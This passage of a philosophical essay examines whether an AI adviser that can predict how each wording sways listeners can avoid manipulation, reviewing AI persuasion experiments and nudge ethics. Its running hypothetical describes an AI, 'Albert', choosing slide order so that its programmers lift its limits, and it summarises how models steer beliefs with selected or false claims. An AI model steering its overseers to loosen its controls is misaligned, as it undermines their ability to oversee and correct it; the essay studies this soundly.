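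The effect on general principles is less reliable. In 2012, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect (roughly, that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect) after reading the cases in one order, and 46% did after reading them in the other. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, a small difference in the opposite direction. An adviser could apparently change what philosophers think of a case by choosing what they read first, but it couldn't reliably change the principle they endorse afterwards.

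Of the two dilemmas, Switch and Push, order moved opinion more on the one where people were already close to neutral. This suggests that presentation mainly affects what people conclude when they are torn, so an adviser may be decisive only where the reasons are balanced, not everywhere. However, two dilemmas are a small sample.

### Averages and individuals

The same change in an average can come from very different patterns among individuals. The philosophers chose the risky programme 79% of the time under one wording and 32% under the other. Each of them falls into one of four groups, according to what they would choose under each wording. We can't tell from the experiment how large each group is, because nobody answered the same problem afresh in both wordings, but the two percentages limit the possible sizes.

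| What the person would do | If nobody goes against the trend | If as many as possible do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the risky programme under both wordings | 32% | 11% |
| Choose the safe programme under both wordings | 21% | 0% |
| Choose the risky one only when the options count deaths | 47% | 68% |
| Choose the risky one only when the options count lives saved | 0% | 21% |

Both columns fit the results exactly, but wording decides the choice for 47% of philosophers in the first and 89% in the second. The true figure could be anywhere in that range.

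Suppose an adviser wants people to choose the risky programme. If it knows only the averages, it will describe deaths to everyone and succeed 79% of the time. If it also knows how each person responds, it still gets 79% under the first column, because the other 21% would choose the safe programme regardless. Under the second column it gets 100%, by describing lives saved to the other 21%, who react in the unusual way. So average effects can understate what an adviser that can predict each person's response could do, and we can't tell from the experiments by how much.

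### Persuasion by AI systems

A conversation gives an adviser far more choices than a single wording does. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments so far, in which 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a fixed position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, the conversation raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

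The most effective instruction was to offer plenty of facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction just to be as persuasive as possible. Some more psychological strategies, such as recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than that basic instruction. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the conversation to the listener added less than half a point on average and never more than one.

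AI systems have also been more persuasive than expert humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems shifted views on UK policies by about 13.9 points compared with a control conversation, while elite debaters, four of them world champions, shifted them by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

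The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in average persuasion. This figure describes group averages, so it is weak evidence about why any particular person changed their mind.

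These effects fade. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment, people gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus after a conversation with an AI than after a control conversation, and 7 pence more after one with a professional fundraiser. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The fading would hardly matter for an adviser like Albert, because its programmers need to hold their new opinion only until that afternoon, when they lift the limits.

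### Does it work with the truth?

Many of the claims in these conversations were false. In the 2025 experiments, fact-checking rated 81% of claims accurate overall, but 29.7% were inaccurate in the conditions built for maximum persuasion. Those conditions moved people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who initially disagreed. Telling one version of GPT-4o to focus on information cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.

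The falsehoods may still have been a by-product. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, which made it slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and people could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. This suggests that a model with enough true claims could be as persuasive without the false ones. On many questions, though, one side has fewer good true claims than the other.

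*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model. The researchers randomly told the model to argue for or against the theory, to measure how far the same system could push similar people in opposite directions. In conversations with a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, belief started at about 55 on a 100-point scale. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, so the model's instructions determined which side of the midpoint average belief ended on.

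With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, the shifts were 11.9 points up and 12.9 down. When the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments in the third experiment, the downward shift was still 11.0 points, but the upward shift dropped to 4.6. About 91% of the theories were false according to the researchers' fact-checks, so the instruction mostly weakened arguments for false conclusions and left arguments for true ones intact.

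Some of that drop came from the model failing to promote the theory when instructed to. This happened in 15% of those conversations, often because it began laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing the opposite. When it did follow instructions, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. Costello and colleagues think it did this by paltering (using true statements to create a false impression), stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context. The test was imperfect, since 5.9% of the model's claims in favour of the theories were still false. But it suggests that truthfulness reduces an adviser's power to steer people without removing it, and reduces it most when the evidence is lopsided.

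People's beliefs also recovered quickly. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. An adviser that can decide what people conclude when it is their only source may lose that control as soon as they hear from someone else.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested manipulative tactics in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered public policy, investments and health supplements. One group talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had been given a hidden goal and told to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt. A second group talked to the same model with the same kind of hidden goal, but it had been told not to deceive people or invent information. A third group read one-sided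 cards instead of talking to an AI.

In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use such tactics, and 8.8% did when it was given only the goal. The two versions were about equally good at changing people's minds on policy, and both did better than the cards. On investments, the version told to use the tactics was better at strengthening views people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing them. On health, it reversed more views than the cards did, while the version with only a hidden goal strengthened fewer. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief, while casting doubt on the listener's surroundings or vilifying others was associated with more. Forbidding the listed tactics would remove something objectionable, but on policy questions it would apparently leave most of the influence in place.

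None of these experiments isolates the effect of presentation. The model arguing for a conspiracy theory uses different facts from the model arguing against it, and more facts than a reader could check. Few experiments seem to give an AI a fixed set of true statements, let it choose only the order, wording and emphasis, and measure what readers conclude.

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 model configurations on 160 invented scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. The models summarised the facts once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as getting people to enrol. With a goal, they still included about 99% of the facts on both sides. But they put favourable facts first more often, by about 11 percentage points across the pairs of facts compared, and slanted the language, for instance by writing that a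 cost was "just $8,900". Most models showed almost no distortion in legal scenarios. The main results show that models will rearrange true facts to suit a goal without being told how, but they cover only the summaries, so they don't show how much the summaries would sway readers.

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated topics. Some pages included an AI summary that emphasised either benefits or harms. People's attitudes, intentions and support for policies moved towards the summary's side. Placing the summary at the top of the page rather than the middle made the change in attitudes modestly larger but did not affect intentions or support for policies.

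### How close this comes to a decisive adviser

These results fall far short of showing that a persuader can decide what people conclude. About half of those who had opposed the position still didn't support it after a conversation with the best persuader anyone has tested at this scale, which was not required to tell the truth. When limited to true claims, GPT-4o changed belief in mostly false theories by less than five points. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, only 7% of people moved 40 points or more towards the conspiracy theory, while 16% moved that far away from it.

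People also differ in how easily they are moved. Across all four experiments, Costello and colleagues estimated that arguing for a theory rather than against it made a difference of 17.5 points among the least movable quarter of people and 39.1 among the most movable quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to move, and frequent users of AI were harder to move. An adviser that could choose its listeners would look much closer to deciding what they conclude than one that had to take whoever came.

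A decisive adviser must also know in advance what each presentation will do, and present systems are not good at predicting this. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, sometimes with a hidden incentive in its instructions. Language models' predictions of how far each person's belief had moved correlated with the real changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, which accounts for between 9% and 25% of the variation between people. The predictions were also consistently too small.

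Better prediction could make a large difference. Suppose an adviser drafts n truthful replies and sends the one it expects to work best. If the drafts' effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the adviser's predictions correlate with the real effects at r, then the average gain over sending a random draft is r × σ × m(n). Here m(n) is the expected highest of n draws from a standard bell curve, which is about 1.6 for 12 drafts and 3.2 for 1,000. An adviser with r = 0.3 and 12 drafts gains about half a standard deviation. With the same listener and the same kind of material, an adviser with perfect predictions and 1,000 drafts gains 3.2 standard deviations, more than six times as much.

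This illustration isn't a forecast, because real effects have to level off somewhere. But it shows why the small gains from such methods so far are weak evidence of how far people can be steered. The 2025 experiments included a crude version, in which a second model picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. It added 2.3 points for open-source models and only 0.6 for commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' drafts were too alike. The tailoring that added less than half a point relied on details such as age, party and a short statement of the person's views, and Albert knows far more than this about its programmers.

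There are also reasons to expect a limit on persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with only 1.6 points more persuasion, and the commercial models showed no reliable increase. If models have an advantage over human debaters because they write more claims faster, that advantage will stop growing once they write as much as people can read. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention theories that human psychology sets a hard limit on persuasion. None of this shows where the limit is for a system that chooses its words by predicting how a particular person will respond, because nobody has tested one that does this well.

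Warnings can also help listeners resist persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested short warnings that AI systems may present information selectively. One version also told people which side the AI had been instructed to argue for, which is what the suspicious buyers in Grossman's and Milgrom's models need to know. Such a warning may do more than labelling a message as AI-generated, which Hackenburg and colleagues note has not reduced persuasion so far. But people can be given this warning only if somebody knows which way the adviser leans.

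Most of this evidence comes from questions on which people's opinions had room to change. Costello and colleagues recruited people who were unsure about their conspiracy theory, and the first policy issues in the 2025 experiments had moderate public support. So the experiments are most informative about an adviser that tips close decisions. They are much weaker evidence that any adviser could use true statements alone to lead people to either answer when the reasons clearly favor one.

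## Why full prediction seems to leave no innocent choice

Critics who think foresight like Albert's would defeat the non-manipulation norm have two main arguments. The moral argument is that an adviser who can predict every effect of its words does nothing wrong by choosing them for their effects. The conceptual argument is that the idea of manipulation stops making sense once an adviser understands a listener well enough.

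### The cafeteria manager

The moral argument comes from the debate about nudges, which are small changes to how choices are presented that predictably steer people without removing options or changing financial incentives. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made nudges famous, imagined Carolyn, a director of school food services who knows that students tend to take the food they notice most. Some food has to go at eye level, so every layout influences what students take. Thaler and Sunstein concluded that Carolyn should choose the layout that makes students better off.

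Critics replied that although influence may be inevitable, designing it isn't. An unplanned layout affects what students eat, but it doesn't give anyone else control over their choice. Many supporters of nudging accept this reply. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, argue that the reply fails when the designer can predict the effects of every layout, including the one that would result if she did nothing.

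In Ivanković and Moles's example, Carolyn manages a single cafeteria. A customer who has read about using visual cues to promote healthy eating recognises her layout and complains that she is manipulating him. Carolyn answers that she has a fairly good idea what her customers will choose under any layout, and that she had to pick one. Ivanković and Moles think this answer is good enough. It would not be good enough from Naïve Bill, who has studied the subject for a week and knows the effect of only one arrangement. If Bill uses that arrangement, his customers have a fair complaint, because he could have chosen one whose effect he didn't know.

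The customer then organises a protest, and Carolyn loses her job. The remaining staff, who know nothing about behaviour, happen to put up almost the same layout. Their new manager, James, knows as much about behaviour as Carolyn. He sees what the layout will do and is happy to leave it alone. James has done nothing, but according to Ivanković and Moles, the customer has exactly as much reason to complain as before, if any.

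Applied to advice, the argument goes like this:

1. The adviser must present the truth in some way, and saying nothing is also a choice.
2. It can predict what the listener will conclude in each case.
3. So whatever it does, it controls what the listener concludes.
4. When someone can predict results this reliably, it makes little moral difference whether they act or leave things alone, or whether they intend a result or only foresee it.
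5. So a presentation is no more innocent because the adviser left it as it was, or did not choose it for its effect.
6. Nobody is at fault merely for doing something they cannot avoid.
7. So choosing a presentation for its effect is not wrong in itself, though the direction in which it steers people may be.

Suppose Albert drafted the committee version of its slides before it modelled anyone. If the argument is right, showing that version and ignoring its predictions would put Albert in James's position, and it would deserve no credit for leaving the slides alone, even though that might seem safest.

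For Ivanković and Moles, having control over what people eat requires knowing what moving the salads does. Bill and Carolyn are equally free to move them, but Carolyn's knowledge gives her the kind of control that worries critics of nudging. It also prevents her from giving that control up.

They also discuss whether customers can escape the layout's influence by thinking harder. Carolyn could put up posters explaining how layouts affect people, and a student called Jeff might stop to read them for several days. But when his exams approach, he stops noticing them and the layout influences him again. Nobody has enough attention to reflect on every choice. A decisive adviser would make this worse, because it could predict when Jeff would stop reading.

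### Two limits and an odd result

Carolyn's predictions are about groups. She can't predict what the disgruntled customer will eat, just as a casino designer knows that most gamblers will leave with less money but not whether a particular one will pull the lever. Albert can predict what each programmer will do, which makes its control harder to deny and the complaint against it more serious. Carolyn can tell the customer that she never knew what he would have for lunch, but Albert has no such defense to offer the programmers.

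Ivanković and Moles also don't say which way to steer. Carolyn might promote health, profit or vegan food, and her customers can still object to any of these. The argument shows only that leaving a layout alone doesn't make it better. For advisers, this would leave the non-manipulation norm empty, because Albert could choose either version without breaking it and would need other moral rules to decide between them.

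The contrast between Carolyn and Bill implies that Bill could remove his customers' complaint just by learning what all the other layouts do. He could spend an evening learning this, then put the same food in the same places the next morning for the same reason, and they would no longer have a complaint. Ivanković and Moles treat full prediction as a threshold, so a manager who can predict the effects of several layouts, but not the rest, hasn't reached it. An adviser would therefore have to obey the rule against manipulation until it could predict the effect of everything it might say, and then the rule would no longer apply. It would be odd for the rule to exempt only the most powerful advisers.

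They could answer that Carolyn has more to account for than Bill, because she is responsible for effects she foresees but doesn't want. If she prominently displays iron-enriched food, which helps most customers but can seriously harm the few whose bodies store too much iron, she can't excuse herself by saying she was only thinking of the majority. This is a fair answer about harm, but it doesn't explain why the complaint about manipulation should disappear.

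Ivanković and Moles also concede that a community could avoid the situation by keeping experts out of the manager's job or by randomising layouts, though they think either would usually be impractical or waste useful knowledge. A close equivalent of the first option for AI would be to forbid a system to model what its users will decide. But the system could not easily follow that rule if it needed much the same model to explain things clearly.

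### Foreseeing and intending

The argument depends mostly on the claim that reliable prediction removes the important difference between intending a result and foreseeing it. Ivanković and Moles cite experiments by Joshua Knobe in which people often judged a harm to be intentional even though the person responsible had only foreseen it. They also note that people don't usually judge foreseen benefits this way. The experiments therefore give little support to the claim when an adviser steers someone towards a good decision. They also show how people use the word "intentional", which may not match what is right or wrong. Ivanković and Moles leave open how much intention matters, and say the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks it affects what is permissible.

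James's case suggests that doing nothing can be as bad as acting. He is happy with the layout and presumably would have changed it if it had promoted food he disapproved of, so he gets what he wants by leaving the shelves alone. To test whether foreseeing an effect is as bad as intending it, we need a different manager, who leaves the shelves alone because moving them would mean closing for a day, and would do so whether they promoted salad or doughnuts. She knows what her customers will eat, but this doesn't affect her decision.

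The customer seems to have less to complain about in her case. If so, an adviser that can't be neutral in effect might still be neutral in aim, and this would make a moral difference. Such an adviser might not be useful, though. Byrnes doubts that an AI could explain anything difficult without caring what people ended up believing.

### If every wording manipulates

Another version of the moral argument assumes that the adviser manipulates people. In *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, Director considers a doctor who can tell a patient either that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die. Nearly every treatment has good and bad sides, so any description must emphasise one, and even a doctor who gives both figures must give one first. Director grants, for the sake of argument, that this is manipulation and that manipulation always counts against an action.

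But if the doctor manipulates the patient whatever she says, all her options share this fault, so it can't help her choose between them. Similarly, if two houses are on the same noisy road, the noise is a reason to dislike both but not to prefer one. Director concludes that the wrong of manipulation becomes "moot", and that the doctor should use the wording that leads the patient to the option in the patient's interest, meaning the one that best achieves what the patient wants.

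The wrong cancels out only if it is the same size in every option. Suppose that 80% of a doctor's patients agree to an operation if they hear only the survival rate, and 50% if they hear only the death rate. If they hear both, 67% agree when survival comes first and 63% when death does. With one figure, the doctor's choice of wording changes the rate of agreement by 30 percentage points, but with both figures her choice of order changes it by only four. These numbers are invented, but several framing experiments suggest that people are harder to sway when they see both wordings. If manipulation comes in degrees, the wrong is smaller when she gives both figures, so she has a reason to do so even though the order she chooses still influences some patients.

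If a decisive adviser knows that a patient's answer depends on which figure comes first, giving both figures leaves the adviser with just as much control over that patient as giving one. Presentations can still differ in other ways that matter. Albert's horror-film slides and its committee version both determine what the programmers do, but only the horror-film slides exploit the programmers' weaknesses. Even if every presentation manipulates people, some may do it much more than others.

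The patient's interest may also fail to settle how the doctor should word things when the doctor most needs it to. In the lung cancer experiment, people had to weigh the next few months against later years. A doctor can serve the interest of a patient who knows how much she values each, but a patient who hasn't decided may not have such an interest yet, and she is probably the easiest to sway. Director says that what a patient wants can also take shape in conversation with the doctor. This is true, but it means that the doctor's wording may help create the interest that the doctor is supposed to consult when choosing that wording.

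Director mainly asks whether framing makes consent invalid, and the answer may well be no. In one of Director's examples, a salesman truthfully says that 90% of his couches last over five years, knowing that the buyer would be less keen if he mentioned the 10% that don't. The sale seems valid, and few people would expect the salesman to explain framing effects first. But Director agrees that a doctor can wrong a patient who has validly consented, for example by steering her towards a treatment that is bad for her. So a norm for advisers can reasonably be stricter than the conditions for valid consent.

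### The subway passenger

Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, answers the inevitability argument with an example. Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. As the doors close, he deliberately bumps a rival for the job onto the platform to make him late. Some bumping was inevitable, but this clearly doesn't excuse what Jones did. Noggle argues that some unintentional non-rational influence is likewise inevitable, but that this doesn't by itself justify using such influence on purpose.

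Director replies that if Jones must bump into somebody, he should do it in a way that harms nobody or does some good. The example would then show that we shouldn't nudge people into harm, but not that nudging itself is wrong.

We can check this by removing the harm. Suppose Jones knows the rival would hate the job and pushes him off the train for his own good. Most people would still think Jones had no right to do it. Noggle makes a similar point about manipulation. If it were wrong only when it harmed people, showing that a well-meant nudge helps them would end the debate about whether it wrongfully manipulates them, and it plainly doesn't.

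But Jones could have bumped into people on the subway without pushing anyone onto the platform. Albert has no such harmless option, because every version of the slides leads to a decision, and so does silence. A closer comparison would be a car so full that, when the doors open, Jones will push out either his rival on his left or another passenger on his right, depending on which way he turns.

In this case it isn't Jones's fault that somebody ends up on the platform. He would still be at fault if he turned left to get the job, but he would have done nothing wrong if he turned left because the passenger on his right was frail and might have fallen. The rival misses his interview either way, so the difference lies in Jones's reason for turning. Ivanković and Moles would have trouble explaining this, because they hold that when an expert can predict every effect, whether an arrangement is permissible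 depends only on what it promotes.

### From "not neutral" to "manipulative"

Influence that favours a conclusion isn't always manipulation, as the example of the doctor with the scan of a broken wrist shows. So even if no presentation is neutral, it doesn't follow that every presentation manipulates, though people often make that inference.

A more plausible idea is that people manipulate whenever they influence someone by anything other than reasons. Director uses a similar rough definition, that manipulation is influence that isn't coercion, deception or persuasion. By this definition, a slide's position would be manipulative if it affected the programmers' decision, but harmless things such as dressing up for a job interview would also count as manipulation.

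Cohen (2025) takes this objection further in *An Elusive Concept*. "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a sneer, and the listener usually works out which from the speaker's tone and manner. Tone and manner are not reasons. If using them is enough to make a remark manipulative, Cohen says, then "all of language is manipulation". A rule against manipulation in this sense would be useless to everyone, whether or not they could predict the effects of their words.

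Perhaps influence is manipulation only if the speaker also foresees it. This would at least explain why prediction matters, since a speaker who doesn't know what her tone will do would be innocent. But a patient might ask, "What are my chances of surviving?" and his doctor might say, "Ninety per cent," knowing that the operation would sound worse if she said that ten per cent of patients die. She has answered the question he asked, and few people would call this manipulation.

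So manipulation has to involve something more, such as choosing words for their non-rational effect or exploiting a weakness in the listener. An adviser then doesn't count as a manipulator just because every way it could put the truth decides what the listener concludes. To show that it can't avoid manipulating, someone would have to show that every presentation open to it also has this extra feature.

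### Does the concept depend on uncaused choices?

Byrnes doesn't need a very broad definition of manipulation for his argument, because he questions whether there is anything to define. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he looked for a notion of manipulation precise enough to build into a future AI's goals and came to suspect that none exists.

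He begins with the idea that when an animal or a person keeps surprising us, we tend to see the unpredictability as part of what they are rather than as a gap in our knowledge. We therefore picture a person as having a will that causes things but has no cause itself. Learning about the causes of a choice then makes it seem less free. Someone who finds out that a hormone from their empty stomach is making them want food may feel slightly like its puppet. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we use the same picture to blame Bob's will for the press.

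The argument can be put in four steps:

1. People think that someone was manipulated when they trace that person's action back to another person's will instead of the person's own.
2. The tracing can stop at a will only if nothing further back caused it.
3. There are always causes further back, including things that other people said, and a better model of the listener reveals more of them.
4. So an adviser that can model a listener completely has no principled place to stop, and the idea can't help it distinguish counsel from manipulation.

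In Albert's case, the programmers lift the limits because of the order of the slides, which Albert chose because of its goals. But the programmers gave Albert those goals, and they had their own reasons, teachers and employers. If the manipulator is whoever started this chain of causes, it is hard to see who that could be.

Byrnes doesn't claim that this alone proves manipulation doesn't exist. He told one commenter that he discussed free will partly to make readers less confident. People can be sure that socks are real without defining them, and he wanted readers to stop assuming that the same must be true of manipulation. He then went through the existing proposals for a precise definition and found a problem with each. For example, Abram Demski has suggested that we see something as an agent when we can predict its ends better than the means it will use. Byrnes objects that a person brainwashed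 by an AI into wanting paperclips would still be an agent in this sense, as long as they pursued paperclips cleverly enough.

The claim that the norm is indeterminate rests partly on a failed search for a definition, and a later search might succeed. Byrnes also sets an unusually high standard, since he wants a definition that would constrain a superhuman system even if some of its other goals gave it reason to evade it. Most moral concepts, including cruelty and fairness, couldn't meet that standard, yet people don't usually conclude that there is no fact about which acts are cruel.

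### Attempts to rescue the concept

Several commenters on Byrnes's post thought he had given up too easily. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that a precise notion of non-manipulation probably exists, although he couldn't say what it is. Intelligent systems solve hard problems by dividing them into smaller ones. A part working on one small problem could often do better by taking over the other parts and making them work on it too. If the parts kept doing this to one another, the system would never finish anything complicated. Wentworth inferred that any general intelligence must have some way of stopping its parts from manipulating each other, and guessed that different systems would arrive at a similar way of doing it.

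Byrnes replied with the example of someone who needs to dry a wool sweater before going out. They don't put it in a very hot dryer, because they keep in the back of their mind that they want to look nice. Wentworth answered that people do get caught up in a task and lose sight of why they began it. Byrnes agreed, but said that they notice the failure afterwards and learn to do better. He saw no lesson here for AI beyond the obvious one, that a system should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind.

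Even if Wentworth is right about minds, his notion might not transfer to advisers. The parts of a mind serve a common goal, so we can say that one part has wrongly taken over another when that goal suffers. Albert and its programmers have no common goal that settles whether the contract matters more than the danger. Albert also doesn't overwrite anything, because the programmers care about both the contract and the danger before and after they see the slides. Only their decision depends on which version they see.

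Max Harms, who has tried to formally define related ideas, said Byrnes was "throwing out too much baby" with the bathwater. We can talk about what a system wants without believing in uncaused wills. Engineers say a thermostat controls for a temperature because it acts to reduce the gap between the actual and set temperatures. Harms thought much of the ordinary picture could be rescued in this way with a little work. Byrnes partly agreed. He said a muddled concept can have a similar, well-defined counterpart that serves many of the same purposes, and that it is pointless to argue about whether the two are really the same concept.

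Harms's suggestion is useful for describing the adviser. If Albert would add another slide about Bertram whenever the programmers seemed to lean towards the committee, it is controlling for their decision, and we can say so without mentioning free will. The suggestion helps less with the listener. Harms distinguishes what people ultimately value from their plans for getting it. Telling someone that a shop has closed changes their plan, which is fine, but he doesn't want an AI to tell intense stories about the suffering of pigs to change how much someone cares about them. Albert's slides don't fit neatly into either category, because they give the programmers facts that bear on their plans but also affect how much weight the programmers give to a promise.

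Seth Herd accepted that there is no sharp line, but said this need not matter much because people can judge individual cases. Users could tell an instruction-following AI to avoid anything they would consider manipulative and to warn them about borderline cases. In his example, an AI that likes pink ponies admits that it plans to keep describing futures in ways that show how wonderful ponies are. The user can then allow or forbid this. Another commenter objected that someone whom an AI is already steering might approve of things they would reject if they saw the situation from outside. The AI could also arrange things so that nobody asked the awkward question.

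A decisive adviser strengthens this objection, because its description of a borderline case might determine whether the user calls it manipulation. But this would happen only if the user could easily judge the case either way. Albert probably couldn't find a truthful description of the horror-film slides, including why it chose them, that would make the programmers approve of them. Herd's proposal would therefore work best against flagrant manipulation and be least reliable for a choice like the one between the committee version and the deadline version.

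### Predictable choices that are still one's own

Another commenter challenged the assumption that a will must be uncaused. Compatibilism holds that a choice can be free even if it has causes and is easy to predict. If a toddler runs towards a road, anyone who knows her father can predict that he will run after her. The choice is still his, because it comes from what he cares about. Byrnes has said something similar, that if physics determines what people decide, it does so through their deliberation.

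A compatibilist can accept that the causes of Ahmed's action go back beyond both him and Bob, and judge the action by how those causes produced it. Ahmed acted on a false belief that Bob gave him, and he wouldn't have pressed the button if he had known what it did. Someone who could see every cause in Ahmed's brain could see this too, probably more clearly than the rest of us. So better modelling might make it easier to distinguish manipulation from counsel, which is the opposite of what Byrnes expects.

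Compatibilists still have to explain which routes are bad. Their opponents have a well-known argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the manipulation argument. They argue that someone whose whole mind has been secretly reprogrammed by others isn't free, and that people in a universe where everything has a cause would be in the same position, so they wouldn't be free either. Byrnes relies on a similar comparison but concludes that we can't separate manipulated choices from the rest.

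To answer either argument, compatibilists need a relevant difference between reprogramming and ordinary influence, and theories of reasons-responsiveness try to provide one. The difference is easy to find when someone lies, but harder to find in the case of Albert's programmers, who would believe the same truths whichever slides they saw.

### Operating a person like a machine

In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025), Cohen argues that reasons and other influences are usually too mixed together for us to define manipulation by separating them. On his account, we call an influence manipulation when we see it as someone operating another person like a machine. No single feature, including prediction, decides when this comparison fits.

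Two of the examples in Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* resemble the changed Albert case. In one, Daphne would benefit if Gabby chose option D, while Gabby has no preference between A and D. Daphne gives Gabby good reasons to choose B. Once Gabby is used to B, Daphne persuades her to switch to C, and then to D. Gabby reasons well at every step and has no objection to D, but Cohen thinks Daphne has manipulated her. In the other example, someone wants a colleague to be furious with an innocent person. He reports a blunder that the colleague is sure to blame on that person, and waits a few sentences before saying who was really responsible. By then the colleague is angry, and the truth doesn't fully calm him.

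If Cohen is right about these cases, an adviser can manipulate people with sound reasoning and true statements. Daphne had only a rough plan, and an adviser that had worked out exactly how Gabby would respond at each step would fit the comparison with a machine even better.

This is almost the reverse of Byrnes's conclusion. He expects capable AI systems to see people much as programmers see their code, as something that responds predictably to whatever acts on it, and he thinks the idea of manipulation will then no longer seem to apply. For Cohen, seeing an influence as manipulation means seeing it as the operation of a machine.

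They may both be right about different observers. To Albert, everything it says to the programmers might look equally mechanical, so the comparison wouldn't distinguish any of it. The programmers could still use the comparison. If they learned that Albert had searched for the slide order that would get the limits lifted, they would probably feel that it had operated them. They would be less likely to feel this if Albert had used its model of them only to check that they could follow the graphs. People can draw this distinction without any theory of free will, and could use it in writing rules for an AI. Byrnes worries that, under such rules, an AI could gradually change what people regard as manipulation.

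Cohen also denies that manipulation is usually wrong. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025), he argues that treating someone like a machine in this sense need not be disrespectful, and that manipulation often helps people be polite or protect each other's privacy. So a decisive adviser might be unable to avoid what Cohen calls manipulation and still have innocent choices. Manipulation is much more likely to be wrong on a narrower account, such as Noggle's, which treats it as trickery, but nobody has shown that a decisive adviser has to trick anyone. To show that such an adviser has no innocent choice, a critic would need a single account on which its manipulation is both wrong and unavoidable.

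## Judging the adviser by how it chooses its words

An adviser could borrow the defence of the cafeteria manager whose only reason for not rearranging her shelves is to avoid closing for a day. On this defence, the non-manipulation norm governs an adviser's reasons for choosing a presentation, not the presentation's effects. A decisive adviser always brings about some conclusion, but it need not have chosen its words to produce it. Albert could then show the programmers either version of its slides without manipulating them, provided it chose that version for the right sort of reason.

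### Neutral aims in politics

Rawls's distinction between neutrality of aim and neutrality of effect answers a similar problem in politics. Many liberal philosophers hold that a state shouldn't take sides between its citizens' religions and ways of life. But if it teaches every child science and the basics of their legal rights, a strict sect will probably find it harder to keep its young members. Rawls accepted such effects in *Political Liberalism*, but a state can still avoid designing its institutions to favour a particular doctrine. If it teaches these subjects so that children can later take part in public life, it is neutral in aim, even if the sect shrinks.

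Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom*, showed how hard it is to define neutrality by effects. He imagined a country that sells food to one side in a war and has no dealings with the other. Continuing to sell helps the buyer's war effort, and stopping harms it. Anyone who thinks a neutral country must help or hinder both sides equally has to decide what counts as leaving things alone. Neutrality of aim avoids that problem. The country could keep selling because it has always sold food to anyone who pays, and would sell to the other side on the same terms.

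Albert is in a more awkward position than a ministry of education, which can't tell which children will leave the sect. Albert knows exactly what each version will lead to, so people may reasonably doubt that it ignored this when choosing one. Neutrality of aim also only rules out some reasons for choosing a presentation. An adviser still needs a positive reason for its choice, as the state in Rawls's example has for what it teaches.

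### Influence chosen because it works

One possible test is whether the adviser chooses its words to help the listener see the reasons that bear on her decision. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, makes this the test of manipulation. He argues that manipulators don't care whether their method reveals reasons to the other person, though they need not want her to make a mistake. A method reveals reasons if it makes someone more likely to do what the reasons support, and to do it because she recognises those reasons. A picture or a show of emotion can do this as well as an argument can.

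In one of Klenk's cases, a politician who cares nothing for the environment finds that voters care about it. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they accept the arguments and elect her. Klenk thinks she manipulated the voters because she chose her arguments to win votes, even though the arguments were sound and she doesn't seem to have tricked anyone. By contrast, a marketer who puts up a poster describing the real benefits of a new medicine can avoid manipulating people even if she has no interest in what they want from life.

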